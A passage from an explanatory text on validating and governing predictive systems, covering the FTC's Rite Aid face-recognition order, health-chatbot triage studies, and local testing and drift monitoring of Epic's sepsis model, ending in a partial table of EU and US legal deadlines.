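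Rite Aid built a database of "persons of interest", mostly people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes in its stores. It enrolled at least tens of thousands of people, generally kept their images indefinitely and trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Cameras photographed customers as they came in, and software compared each face with the database. If the confidence score for a match exceeded a threshold, employees received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction, but generally not the score. For most people in the database, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and ordered employees not to reveal it.

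Rite Aid asked neither of its two suppliers for evidence of accuracy. The first supplier's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. The company began with a pilot but didn't measure how often the alerts were wrong. An internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance".

Under Rite Aid's image-quality rules, enrolment photographs were supposed to have even lighting, a neutral expression and both ears visible. In practice, staff enrolled blurred stills from security cameras, phone pictures and photographs of video screens. One employee told a supplier that most images from the face-recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many incidents happened at night, when the cameras performed worst.

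The size of the database made the problem worse. In a hypothetical example, if the chance of a false match is one in a million per comparison and each visitor's face is compared with 20,000 entries, about 2% of visitors who are not in the database will trigger an alert. A store with 1,000 visitors a day would get about 20 false alerts, so if two people who are in the database also came in, only 9% of alerts would be correct. If the store compared faces with 200 local entries and still detected both people, it would get one false alert every five days, and 91% of alerts would be correct. Rite Aid's records are consistent with this. Between December 2019 and July 2020, its system produced over 5,000 alerts in stores more than 100 miles from the store that had enrolled the person.

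One photograph, enrolled in the Bronx in May 2020, produced over 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that period. More than 99% of the photograph's alerts came from stores in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match".

The FTC alleged that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be harmed. About 80% of Rite Aid stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with face recognition were in other areas. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where the largest group was Black or Asian, and when the enrolled person had a typically female name. This evidence on accuracy is indirect, because Rite Aid never measured error rates by race or sex. In one store, employees called the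 police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

A federal judge signed the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) on 23 February 2024. It bans Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or on its retail websites for five years. The company had 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them, and had to tell third parties that had received them to do the same.

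The order also sets conditions for face recognition after the ban, and for any other biometric surveillance of customers. Before using such a system, and every year afterwards, Rite Aid must test it under conditions that closely match actual use, measure the error rate and check for differences between demographic groups. It must set and enforce standards for image quality, and review the database monthly to remove any image linked to two or more errors. The company must generally notify customers when it enrols them or acts against them because of an alert, and must investigate their complaints. Rite Aid must stop using the system if it lacks reliable scientific evidence that the system is likely to be accurate, or if it can't promptly remove a risk of substantial harm.

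### Controls, and how they fail

An input check rejects data that fall below a set standard, such as a blurred photograph. Rite Aid had written standards, but staff could still enrol pictures that fell below them. Software that refuses such pictures is harder to bypass than a written rule, but it can check only what it can measure. It would accept a sharp photograph of a pregnant patient's retina even if the system was not meant for pregnant patients. Strict checks can also exclude people. Cataracts cloud the lens and spoil photographs of the retina, so a clinic that rejects failed images without arranging another examination will leave some patients with eye disease unscreened.

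The system therefore needs somewhere to send the cases it declines. In the specimen, excluded patients go straight to a specialist. Referral fails if the specialist has no appointments, or if the system doesn't recognise the cases it should refer. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found the second failure in a consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service can show a banner with a link to a US suicide crisis line. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when a fictional patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same message. It appeared for only four of 14 versions of suicidal messages, and less reliably for patients who had a method in mind than for one who didn't.

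Restricting access is meant to keep untrained people from using a system, but Rite Aid knew that employees without authorisation were using its software. Even a secure login controls only who sees a system's score first. Once a nurse copies it into a patient's record, any colleague who reads the record can use the score for another decision.

Training should cover what the system gets wrong and how users can spot it. Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company kept no proof that employees had received it. Much of the material covered how to navigate the software, and little or none of it covered false alerts. Instructions alone didn't restrain staff. When an alert came with instructions to observe a customer or offer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. The order now requires annual training that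 covers automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

Reviewing each new use in advance gives the organisation a chance to catch a system being extended beyond its original purpose before this causes harm. US bank guidance has long warned about extending models this way. The person proposing the change can edit the statement of intended use, and someone else can ask for evidence for each altered line. This only works if people notice that a use is new. They can miss this when a change, such as replacing a camera, looks like a purchasing decision. Rite Aid changed suppliers without asking the new one for accuracy results, although the old system had produced many false alerts.

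Contracts can divide the work between provider and deployer. The provider might promise to supply test results, state known limits and give notice of updates, while the deployer promises to stay within those limits, keep logs and report errors. Contracts fail when they shift risk to the deployer without giving it the information to manage that risk. Both of Rite Aid's suppliers disclaimed the accuracy of their alerts, and Rite Aid didn't test them, so nobody had established that the system worked. Under the order, future suppliers must agree to provide whatever the company needs for its risk assessment.

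Finally, someone needs the authority to switch the system off, and a rule for when to do so. The eye clinic could suspend use if more than 5% of a month's cases are out of scope. Applying such a rule requires records. Rite Aid required employees to log the outcome of every alert, but over one eight-month period they did not log about two-thirds of them, so the company could not calculate an error rate. The clinic also needs another way to screen patients, because otherwise switching the system off would mean closing the service.

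Controls can weaken one another. Suppose an input check catches 70 of 100 out-of-scope cases and trained users would catch half of the rest, leaving 15. If users assume the software has caught everything and stop looking, 30 get through. A clinic can find out whether its nurses are still looking by occasionally sending a test case that the software is expected to miss and a nurse should catch.

### Chatbots without a single intended use

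The specimen statement works because the eye-disease system performs only one task. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude may draft a letter, explain a blood test and advise on chest pain within a few minutes, for anyone who types a question. No single threshold or list of excluded patients could cover all these uses.

ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, ranked the misuse of these chatbots in health care first among its technology hazards for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* gives three reasons: the chatbots are neither regulated as medical devices nor validated for health care, they sound confident even when unreliable, and patients and clinicians increasingly use them. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis that ECRI cites. In ECRI's test, a chatbot approved placing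 a return electrode, the pad that carries current out of the body during electrosurgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. Following that advice would have put the patient at risk of burns.

The ranking reflects expert judgement rather than a count of injuries, and draws on incident investigations, reporting databases and device tests. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI left out chatbots designed for health, such as ChatGPT Health.

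ECRI advises users always to check a chatbot's answer with a knowledgeable source, but few people seem to do this. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 online workers, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Only 12 of these users had cross-checked the answers, and 30 had followed them. The sample is small, and people were even more likely to follow advice from search engines and health websites. Still, about four in five of these chatbot users skipped the check, so it can't be the main safeguard.

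The strongest evidence on how people use chatbots for medical decisions comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026), a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Participants read scenarios about common illnesses, chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

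When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing care and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

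Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in at least about two-thirds of all conversations, but participants often didn't include it in their answers. On average a model suggested 2.2 conditions, of which about a third were correct, and participants were little better than chance at picking the right ones. Two participants described symptoms of the same type of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

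The participants weren't ill, and the data come from August to October 2024, so the models are now old. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the study suggests that a lack of it wasn't the main obstacle. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in newer versions. The best model was right 74% of the time.

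A chatbot sold for health has a narrower purpose, but its limits are hard to define. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. All 64 were responses to four case descriptions, two of asthma attacks and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. The service made no such error in another 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke.

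*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the same four cases on six other models. With the original instructions, which required a single-letter answer and banned follow-up questions, 17% of responses were not urgent enough. When the models could answer a more natural message in their own words, the figure rose to 50%, although all of those answers advised care the same day. The graders had to fit that advice into a scale that jumped from "emergency department now" to "within 24–48 hours". In a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The researchers couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so its error rate remains uncertain. A provider's statement of intended use should specify the form of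 the answer, since it can change the result this much.

The practical course is to write a separate statement for each use of the chatbot rather than one for the whole chatbot. A hospital might allow staff to draft appointment letters with it but forbid them to ask it for drug doses. A provider can also build a narrower tool on top of a general model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compared a minimally prompted chatbot with two versions of an agent that only helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The trial was offered to 5,960 US adults through Google's health app. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and the agents' users more often reported feeling prepared. Participants answered right after the conversation, so the results don't show whether their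 appointments went better.

A disclaimer is a much weaker limit. A service can state that it is not for diagnosis, but, as Ramaswamy and colleagues argue, people who ask it whether to go to hospital are still using it for triage.

### Compared with what?

Defenders of broad use reply that a chatbot should be judged against what people would otherwise do, and that a tool that makes mistakes can still be better than guessing. Someone with chest pain at night may have no doctor to call, and ECRI itself expects high costs and clinic closures to push more patients towards chatbots.

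Whether a chatbot that gives medical advice does good overall depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose the chatbot gives the right advice 60% of the time, a web search 45% and a doctor 90%. Someone who switches from searching is 15 percentage points more likely to get the right advice, and someone who switches from a doctor is 30 points less likely. If all errors are equally serious, the chatbot does good overall as long as fewer than a third of its users would otherwise have seen a doctor. These numbers are invented, and a provider that wants to argue that its chatbot does good overall needs real ones.

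The evidence so far gives the argument only modest support. In Bean and colleagues' study, the chatbots did no better than the control group, which was a realistic alternative. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients with or without help from a language model. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the help and 2.0% without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the help, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no sign that the model caused harm. It ended in July 2025, and today's much stronger models might do better. Because it tested trained staff, it provides little evidence about patients using a chatbot alone.

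### Off-label use in medical imaging

Doctors sometimes prescribe a medicine off-label, meaning for a patient group or condition outside its approved uses. There is an ethical case for using some imaging software the same way. Suppose a 15-year-old with a head injury reaches a small hospital at three in the morning. The hospital has software that flags possible bleeding on brain scans, but it has been tested only on adults. A specialist won't read the scan for two hours, and a flag could get it read sooner. Keeping strictly to the software's intended use would deny the patient that chance.

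A strict rule can keep new tools from whole groups, such as children and people with rare diseases, because developers have good commercial reasons to test on common types of patient first. It also prevents hospitals from gathering the experience that might justify wider limits.

The objection is that nobody, including the doctor looking at the result, knows how the software performs on such patients. A false all-clear could be worse than no result, so it matters what the exception is for. Reading the teenager's scan sooner because the software flagged it risks delaying someone else's scan, but sending the teenager home because there was no flag would mean relying on software that nobody has tested at this age. The doctor should still examine the scan, tell the family about the lack of testing, and record both the software's output and the final diagnosis.

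An exception that the hospital expects to repeat is a new use and should go through the same review as any other. The recorded cases can help with that review, but useful evidence accumulates slowly. If the software had flagged 19 of the first 20 teenagers with a bleed, its measured sensitivity would be 95%, but the 95% confidence interval would extend down to about 75%.

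## Testing the system where it will be used

An organisation that buys a predictive system usually receives test results from other sites. Local validation, or testing the finished system at the site that will use it, can produce very different results. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. The model regularly scores each hospital patient from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold.

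### The first version at Michigan

Epic released version 1 of its sepsis prediction model in 2018 and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases.

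It flagged 843 cases, but only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time. Over the roughly ten and a half months the data cover, a hospital that followed up every flagged patient would have checked about 22 a day to find about four a week whose treatment was late.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that hospitals should do first. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might have missed. TechTarget quoted a spokesperson as saying the model had identified patients up to four hours before clinicians did.

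The choice of threshold can't explain the low AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would have missed even more cases. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, but it also gives hospitals a reason to test the model themselves before relying on the published figures.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, blamed Epic's definition of sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes do late or not at all.

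A later study of about 77,000 adults at Michigan measured how much this mattered. Version 1's AUROC was 0.87 using scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 using only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture (University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024)). Doctors order that test when they already suspect a serious infection, so much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from their suspicions, which enter the record as tests and treatments.

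### Why results change from site to site

Using doctors' suspicions is a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the outcome without being a sign of the disease itself. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can happen even when the data contain no errors. The order for a blood culture is in the record when the model reads it. But it isn't there earlier, when a warning would be most useful, and it may not be there at a hospital where staff order tests differently. The paper cites models for 42.9 million hospitalisations that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, yet performed nearly as well as published models that used full medical records.

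Images contain shortcuts too. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health. The AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

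Pneumonia appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A rule based only on the hospital system, which ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one, would have had an AUROC of 0.861. The networks were capable of learning such a rule. One that the researchers trained to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time.

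Zech and colleagues tested whether the networks exploited this by building training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each site. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the original sites. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, it did better at the original sites but not in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the size of the drop from 0.931 is uncertain, but the experiment shows how such a drop can arise.

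Van Calster and colleagues describe a similar problem with a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.52, little better than guessing, when researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were similar in age, sex, body mass index and symptoms, and whose X-rays had the same priority and came from similar scanners.

A change in the mix of patients can lower the AUROC even if the model uses no shortcut, because patients who are alike are harder to rank. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The overall figure included 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission,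 and only 0.3% of those involved sepsis. It is easy to rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis, so a hospital that wanted an alarm for its wards would learn little from the 0.89.

Sites also record the same facts in different ways. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. Measuring more carefully at a new site can make predictions worse, because the model's weights were fitted to rougher measurements. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* therefore advises developers to collect data using the procedures of the intended setting or, if they can't, to estimate the effect of the difference in advance.

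Even with the same patients and the same scores, the results depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues compared three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, the definition common in research, identified 5,832 cases and gave an AUROC of 0.89. A definition based on US hospital quality reporting identified 2,366 cases and gave 0.94, and one for public health surveillance identified 3,881 and gave 0.85. Two hospitals could report different figures for the same model because they chose different definitions.

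### What the second version improved

Epic released version 2 in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the new version adopted the Sepsis-3 definition on the advice of doctors from leading health-care organisations, and it let hospitals tune the model on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. To compare the sites, they found the threshold for each one at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

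| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Version 2 was better than version 1 at every site. On the same visits, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 also depended much less on doctors' suspicions. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can indicate sepsis), version 2's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Epic's own figures for version 2, from 0.83 to 0.86, were close to those from the four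 sites.

False alerts remained a problem, since between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. A hospital also can't reuse another hospital's threshold. Each site had tuned its own copy of the model, so the same score meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The 60% figure leaves out many patients who already had sepsis in their first hour in the hospital. The model's scores in that hour are unreliable until a blood count is available, so the researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the criteria before then. If those patients count as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The study also excludes sepsis that staff never treated, because its definition requires a culture and antibiotics.

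Michigan and Oregon, where the model did worst, contributed only large specialist hospitals. Their patients tended to be sicker and to develop sepsis later in their stay. Version 1 showed a similar pattern in nine hospitals, performing worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Its AUROCs across the nine hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A specialist hospital that relied on results from a community hospital would therefore probably overestimate how well the model would perform on its own patients.

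### When the condition is rarer

The invented clinic example earlier showed that more alarms are false when a disease is rarer. A formula gives the size of the effect, where PPV is the positive predictive value and prevalence is the share of people who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

The numerator is the share of all patients whom the model flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags wrongly. With Michigan's figures for version 2, the share flagged correctly is 0.60 × 0.041 = 0.0246 and the share flagged wrongly is 0.17 × 0.959 = 0.1630. The PPV is 0.0246/0.1876, or about 0.13, which matches the reported figure.

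Suppose sepsis is ten times rarer, at 0.41% of visits, and nothing else changes. The PPV falls to about 0.014. In 10,000 visits, correct alerts drop from 246 to 25, while false alerts rise slightly, from 1,630 to 1,693. Staff would check nearly as many alerts as before but find a tenth as many patients with sepsis.

PPV depends on specificity as well as prevalence. Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth had the higher PPV because the model wrongly flagged only 4% of its patients without sepsis, compared with 17% at Michigan. With Michigan's specificity, MetroHealth's PPV would have been about 0.06. A buyer can put its own prevalence into the formula before signing a contract, but it needs local data to find out whether the supplier's sensitivity and specificity figures hold for its own patients.

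### Validating a system locally

A sensible order is to define the outcome, run the system silently, set the threshold, test subgroups, compare the alerts with what staff already notice, measure the workload and the effect on decisions, then decide whether to use the system. The order matters because a team that has seen the results can choose a definition or threshold that makes the system look good.

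The definition should include a time window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied version 1 in two emergency departments in Houston. Of the patients the model flagged, 31.4% had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6% met the criteria within six hours after the alert. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun. Reading some records by hand can also help check that the computerised definition finds the right patients, as Dutta and colleagues did with 35 records chosen at random.

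In a silent test, the system scores real patients as they arrive, but staff don't see the scores. If staff saw them, an alert might prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert would then look correct. Staff could see the alerts in the four-site study, although sepsis rates there stayed close to their earlier levels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 cases. At Michigan's rate of 4.1%, collecting 200 cases would take about 4,900 visits.

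The threshold should reflect how many staff are available to check alerts, as well as the harms of each kind of error. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold of 9 would have caught 82% of sepsis cases but also flagged 19% of patients without sepsis. Staff would have had to assess about nine patients for each case found. A hospital without enough staff to do that has to raise the threshold and accept more missed cases. Either way, it should check the chosen threshold on data from later weeks, since the threshold that worked best for one batch of patients may have done so partly by chance.

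A system can work well overall but badly for one group of patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 for all patients but 0.75 for those over 69, and the model flagged about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. More than half of all sepsis cases were in that age group. Performance did not differ much by sex or race. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

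To find out whether alerts give staff new information, the team picks a sign that staff already suspect the condition, such as a blood culture order, and counts only scores from before that sign. In Houston, the median alert came 0 minutes before sepsis began. Yang and colleagues recommend choosing the sign in advance and repeating the analysis with other signs, because the choice can change the result. At Mass General Brigham, leaving out scores after the first blood culture order did not change the AUROC for Sepsis-3, but leaving out scores after the first lactate order reduced it from 0.89 to 0.75.

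Researchers usually judge a sepsis model by one score per patient, which makes it easy to underestimate the workload from false alerts. In the Boston study, this was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never had sepsis, the highest score of their stay. This method ignores false alerts that a patient with sepsis set off days earlier. It also favours the model because patients without sepsis usually went home within hours, which left little time for a false alert. Measured this way, there were six false alerts for every correct one. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked whether sepsis followed each prediction within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for every correct one, and the average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62.

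Many hospitals mute alerts for several hours after the first one so that staff have fewer to deal with. When the researchers simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alerts silenced later correct ones. Wong and colleagues calculated the AUROC for single predictions differently and found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Staff at their four sites would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the next 12 hours.

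A silent test can't show whether alerts lead to better decisions. To find out, the hospital could switch the alerts on in a few wards and compare time to antibiotics, unnecessary antibiotics, transfers to intensive care and deaths with those in similar wards without alerts. The sepsis studies described here measured how well the model predicted, and none established that patients did better because of it.

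The final decision is easier to defend if the team wrote down its criteria at the start. For example, it might require that the system catch at least 60% of cases before staff suspect sepsis and that staff check no more than ten patients per case. Instead of fully adopting or rejecting the system, a hospital with results like those at Mass General Brigham could use the alarm only in the emergency department and record that limit in its statement of intended use. It could also tune the model and test it again, although Epic recommends at least 35,000 past visits for tuning version 2.

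Employers and lenders can follow the same order, but a silent test does not solve the selective labels problem. Mukundan and colleagues note that testing a hiring model on past employees does not show that it works for the kinds of applicants the employer used to reject. An employer could partly address this by interviewing a random sample of the applicants the model would turn down. The interviews would at least show whether the model is excluding people whom interviewers rate highly.

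### Monitoring for drift

A system that passes a local test can still get worse later, which is called drift. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for predicting kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals that, like EuroSCORE, kept a steady AUROC but increasingly overestimated the risk. Between 2003 and 2012, the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and the patients became older. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUROC every week and found no drift, but their study lasted less than six months.

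The hospital should decide in advance what will trigger a new test. The following triggers are invented examples of what a hospital might use if its silent test gave a sensitivity of 60% and a PPV of 13%.

| What to watch | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged each week | More than a quarter above or below the silent test for two weeks | Look for missing or altered inputs |
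| Share of sepsis cases flagged in time each quarter | Below 50% | Retest the threshold and retune the model if necessary |
| Share of alerts that are correct each quarter | Below 10% | Review the workload and retest the threshold |
| Equipment, software and definitions | New laboratory equipment, a records upgrade, a new model version or a new definition of sepsis | Run the system silently again |
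| Where staff use the system | A new ward or patient group | Review it as a new use and test it there |

A trigger can go off by chance when there are few cases. If the true sensitivity is still 60% and the hospital has 50 sepsis cases a quarter, measured sensitivity will fall below 50% in about 6% of quarters. With 200 cases a quarter, this would almost never happen. A small hospital can measure over a longer period, but it will then notice real problems later.

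A useful system can also appear to drift. If a model predicts deaths and staff save some of the patients it flags, fewer people will die than it predicted. Retraining on the new data could then make the model underestimate the risk for similar patients. The hospital therefore needs to record which patients received extra treatment because of an alert, and to measure patient outcomes as well as the model's accuracy.

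### How often organisations test

Few tests have been published relative to how widely these systems are used. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, searched for independent tests of all Epic's predictive tools from January 2018 to August 2025 and found 22 studies. Three covered version 1 of the sepsis model, which had a combined AUROC of 0.65 across them. By August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1. Many hospitals may have tested the tools without publishing the results, so we can't tell from the review how many did no testing.

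The review suggests that buyers should be cautious about suppliers' figures, but not that they are always wrong. For a tool that predicts which patients will deteriorate, the combined AUROC was 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. For one that predicts death within a year or so, it was 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. Performance varied widely between sites for every tool whose results the researchers could combine. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to at least run a tool silently before using it in care.

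Foundation models, a newer kind of model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks, have a similar gap in evidence. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 705 studies of these models. Only 173 (24.5%) included a confirmed test on independent external data, and only 10 (1.4%) reported evidence on calibration or uncertainty. A hospital that wanted to use one of these models' outputs as probabilities would usually have no evidence that those probabilities were accurate.

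Some published tests are also too small to support firm conclusions. According to *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, 46% of 78 external validation studies published in 2010 had fewer than 100 cases. That count is old, but small samples are still a problem wherever a condition is rare.

### Whether a model can ever count as validated

Van Calster and colleagues argue that each test of a model describes only one place and period, so even good results at dozens of sites don't make it "validated". In one of their examples, researchers tested a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries and found an average AUROC of 0.77. But that average is a poor guide to how the model would perform at a new hospital, where the expected AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.87 and the number of deaths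 could be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice the predicted number.

Calling a model "validated" can also do practical harm. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* notes that people may wrongly assume a "validated" model is approved for clinical use, although many models that have gone through some form of validation perform poorly. Van Calster and colleagues also see no scientific basis for declaring success when the AUROC exceeds a fixed threshold such as 0.7 or 0.8.

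If every hospital had to test every model thoroughly and keep retesting it, the cost would stop many from ever using one, and some patients would lose a useful warning. Cutting irrelevant tests would reduce that cost. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) observe that researchers often test models on whatever data are convenient, and argue for testing in the population and setting where people will use the model. The amount of testing can also depend on the stakes. A model that decides who receives an appointment reminder needs less testing than one that staff rely on to catch sepsis.

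The cost of testing falls hardest on small organisations, which also have fewer cases to test on. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a 95% confidence interval from about 50% to 69%. With 20 cases, the interval would run from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide to show whether the alarm works well.

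Small hospitals can run the silent test for longer or pool their results with similar hospitals that use the same model, threshold and definition of sepsis. An easier check is to review the records of 100 flagged patients. If 13 turn out to have sepsis, the PPV is probably between 8% and 21%, which is precise enough to plan the workload. This check does not reveal missed cases, so someone also needs to look back at patients who developed sepsis and see whether the model flagged them in time.

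Suppliers could make local testing easier. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, propose a way to measure how closely a hospital's patients resemble those in the development data. The developer trains a second neural network to compress and reconstruct the original patients' records. A hospital then runs the network on its own patients, without needing to see the original data, and a large reconstruction error marks a patient as unfamiliar. In a study of Dutch heart-valve patients, some results that were poor overall were as good as the original ones for familiar patients, while some that were acceptable overall included poor performance in particular groups. The method needs local outcomes to measure performance, but a hospital with too few could still learn how many of its patients are unlike anyone in the development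 data.

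## What the law requires in the European Union and the United States

As of December 2026, AI laws are rarely the reason that hospitals test sepsis alarms locally or that employers compare selection rates. The European Union has postponed its main duties for such systems until December 2027 or later, and Colorado's begin in January 2027. US federal regulators have loosened the rules for lenders. Older laws on discrimination and medical devices already apply to AI.

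| Rule | Whom it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit tools | Providers and deployers | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| European equality law | Employers and service providers | In force |
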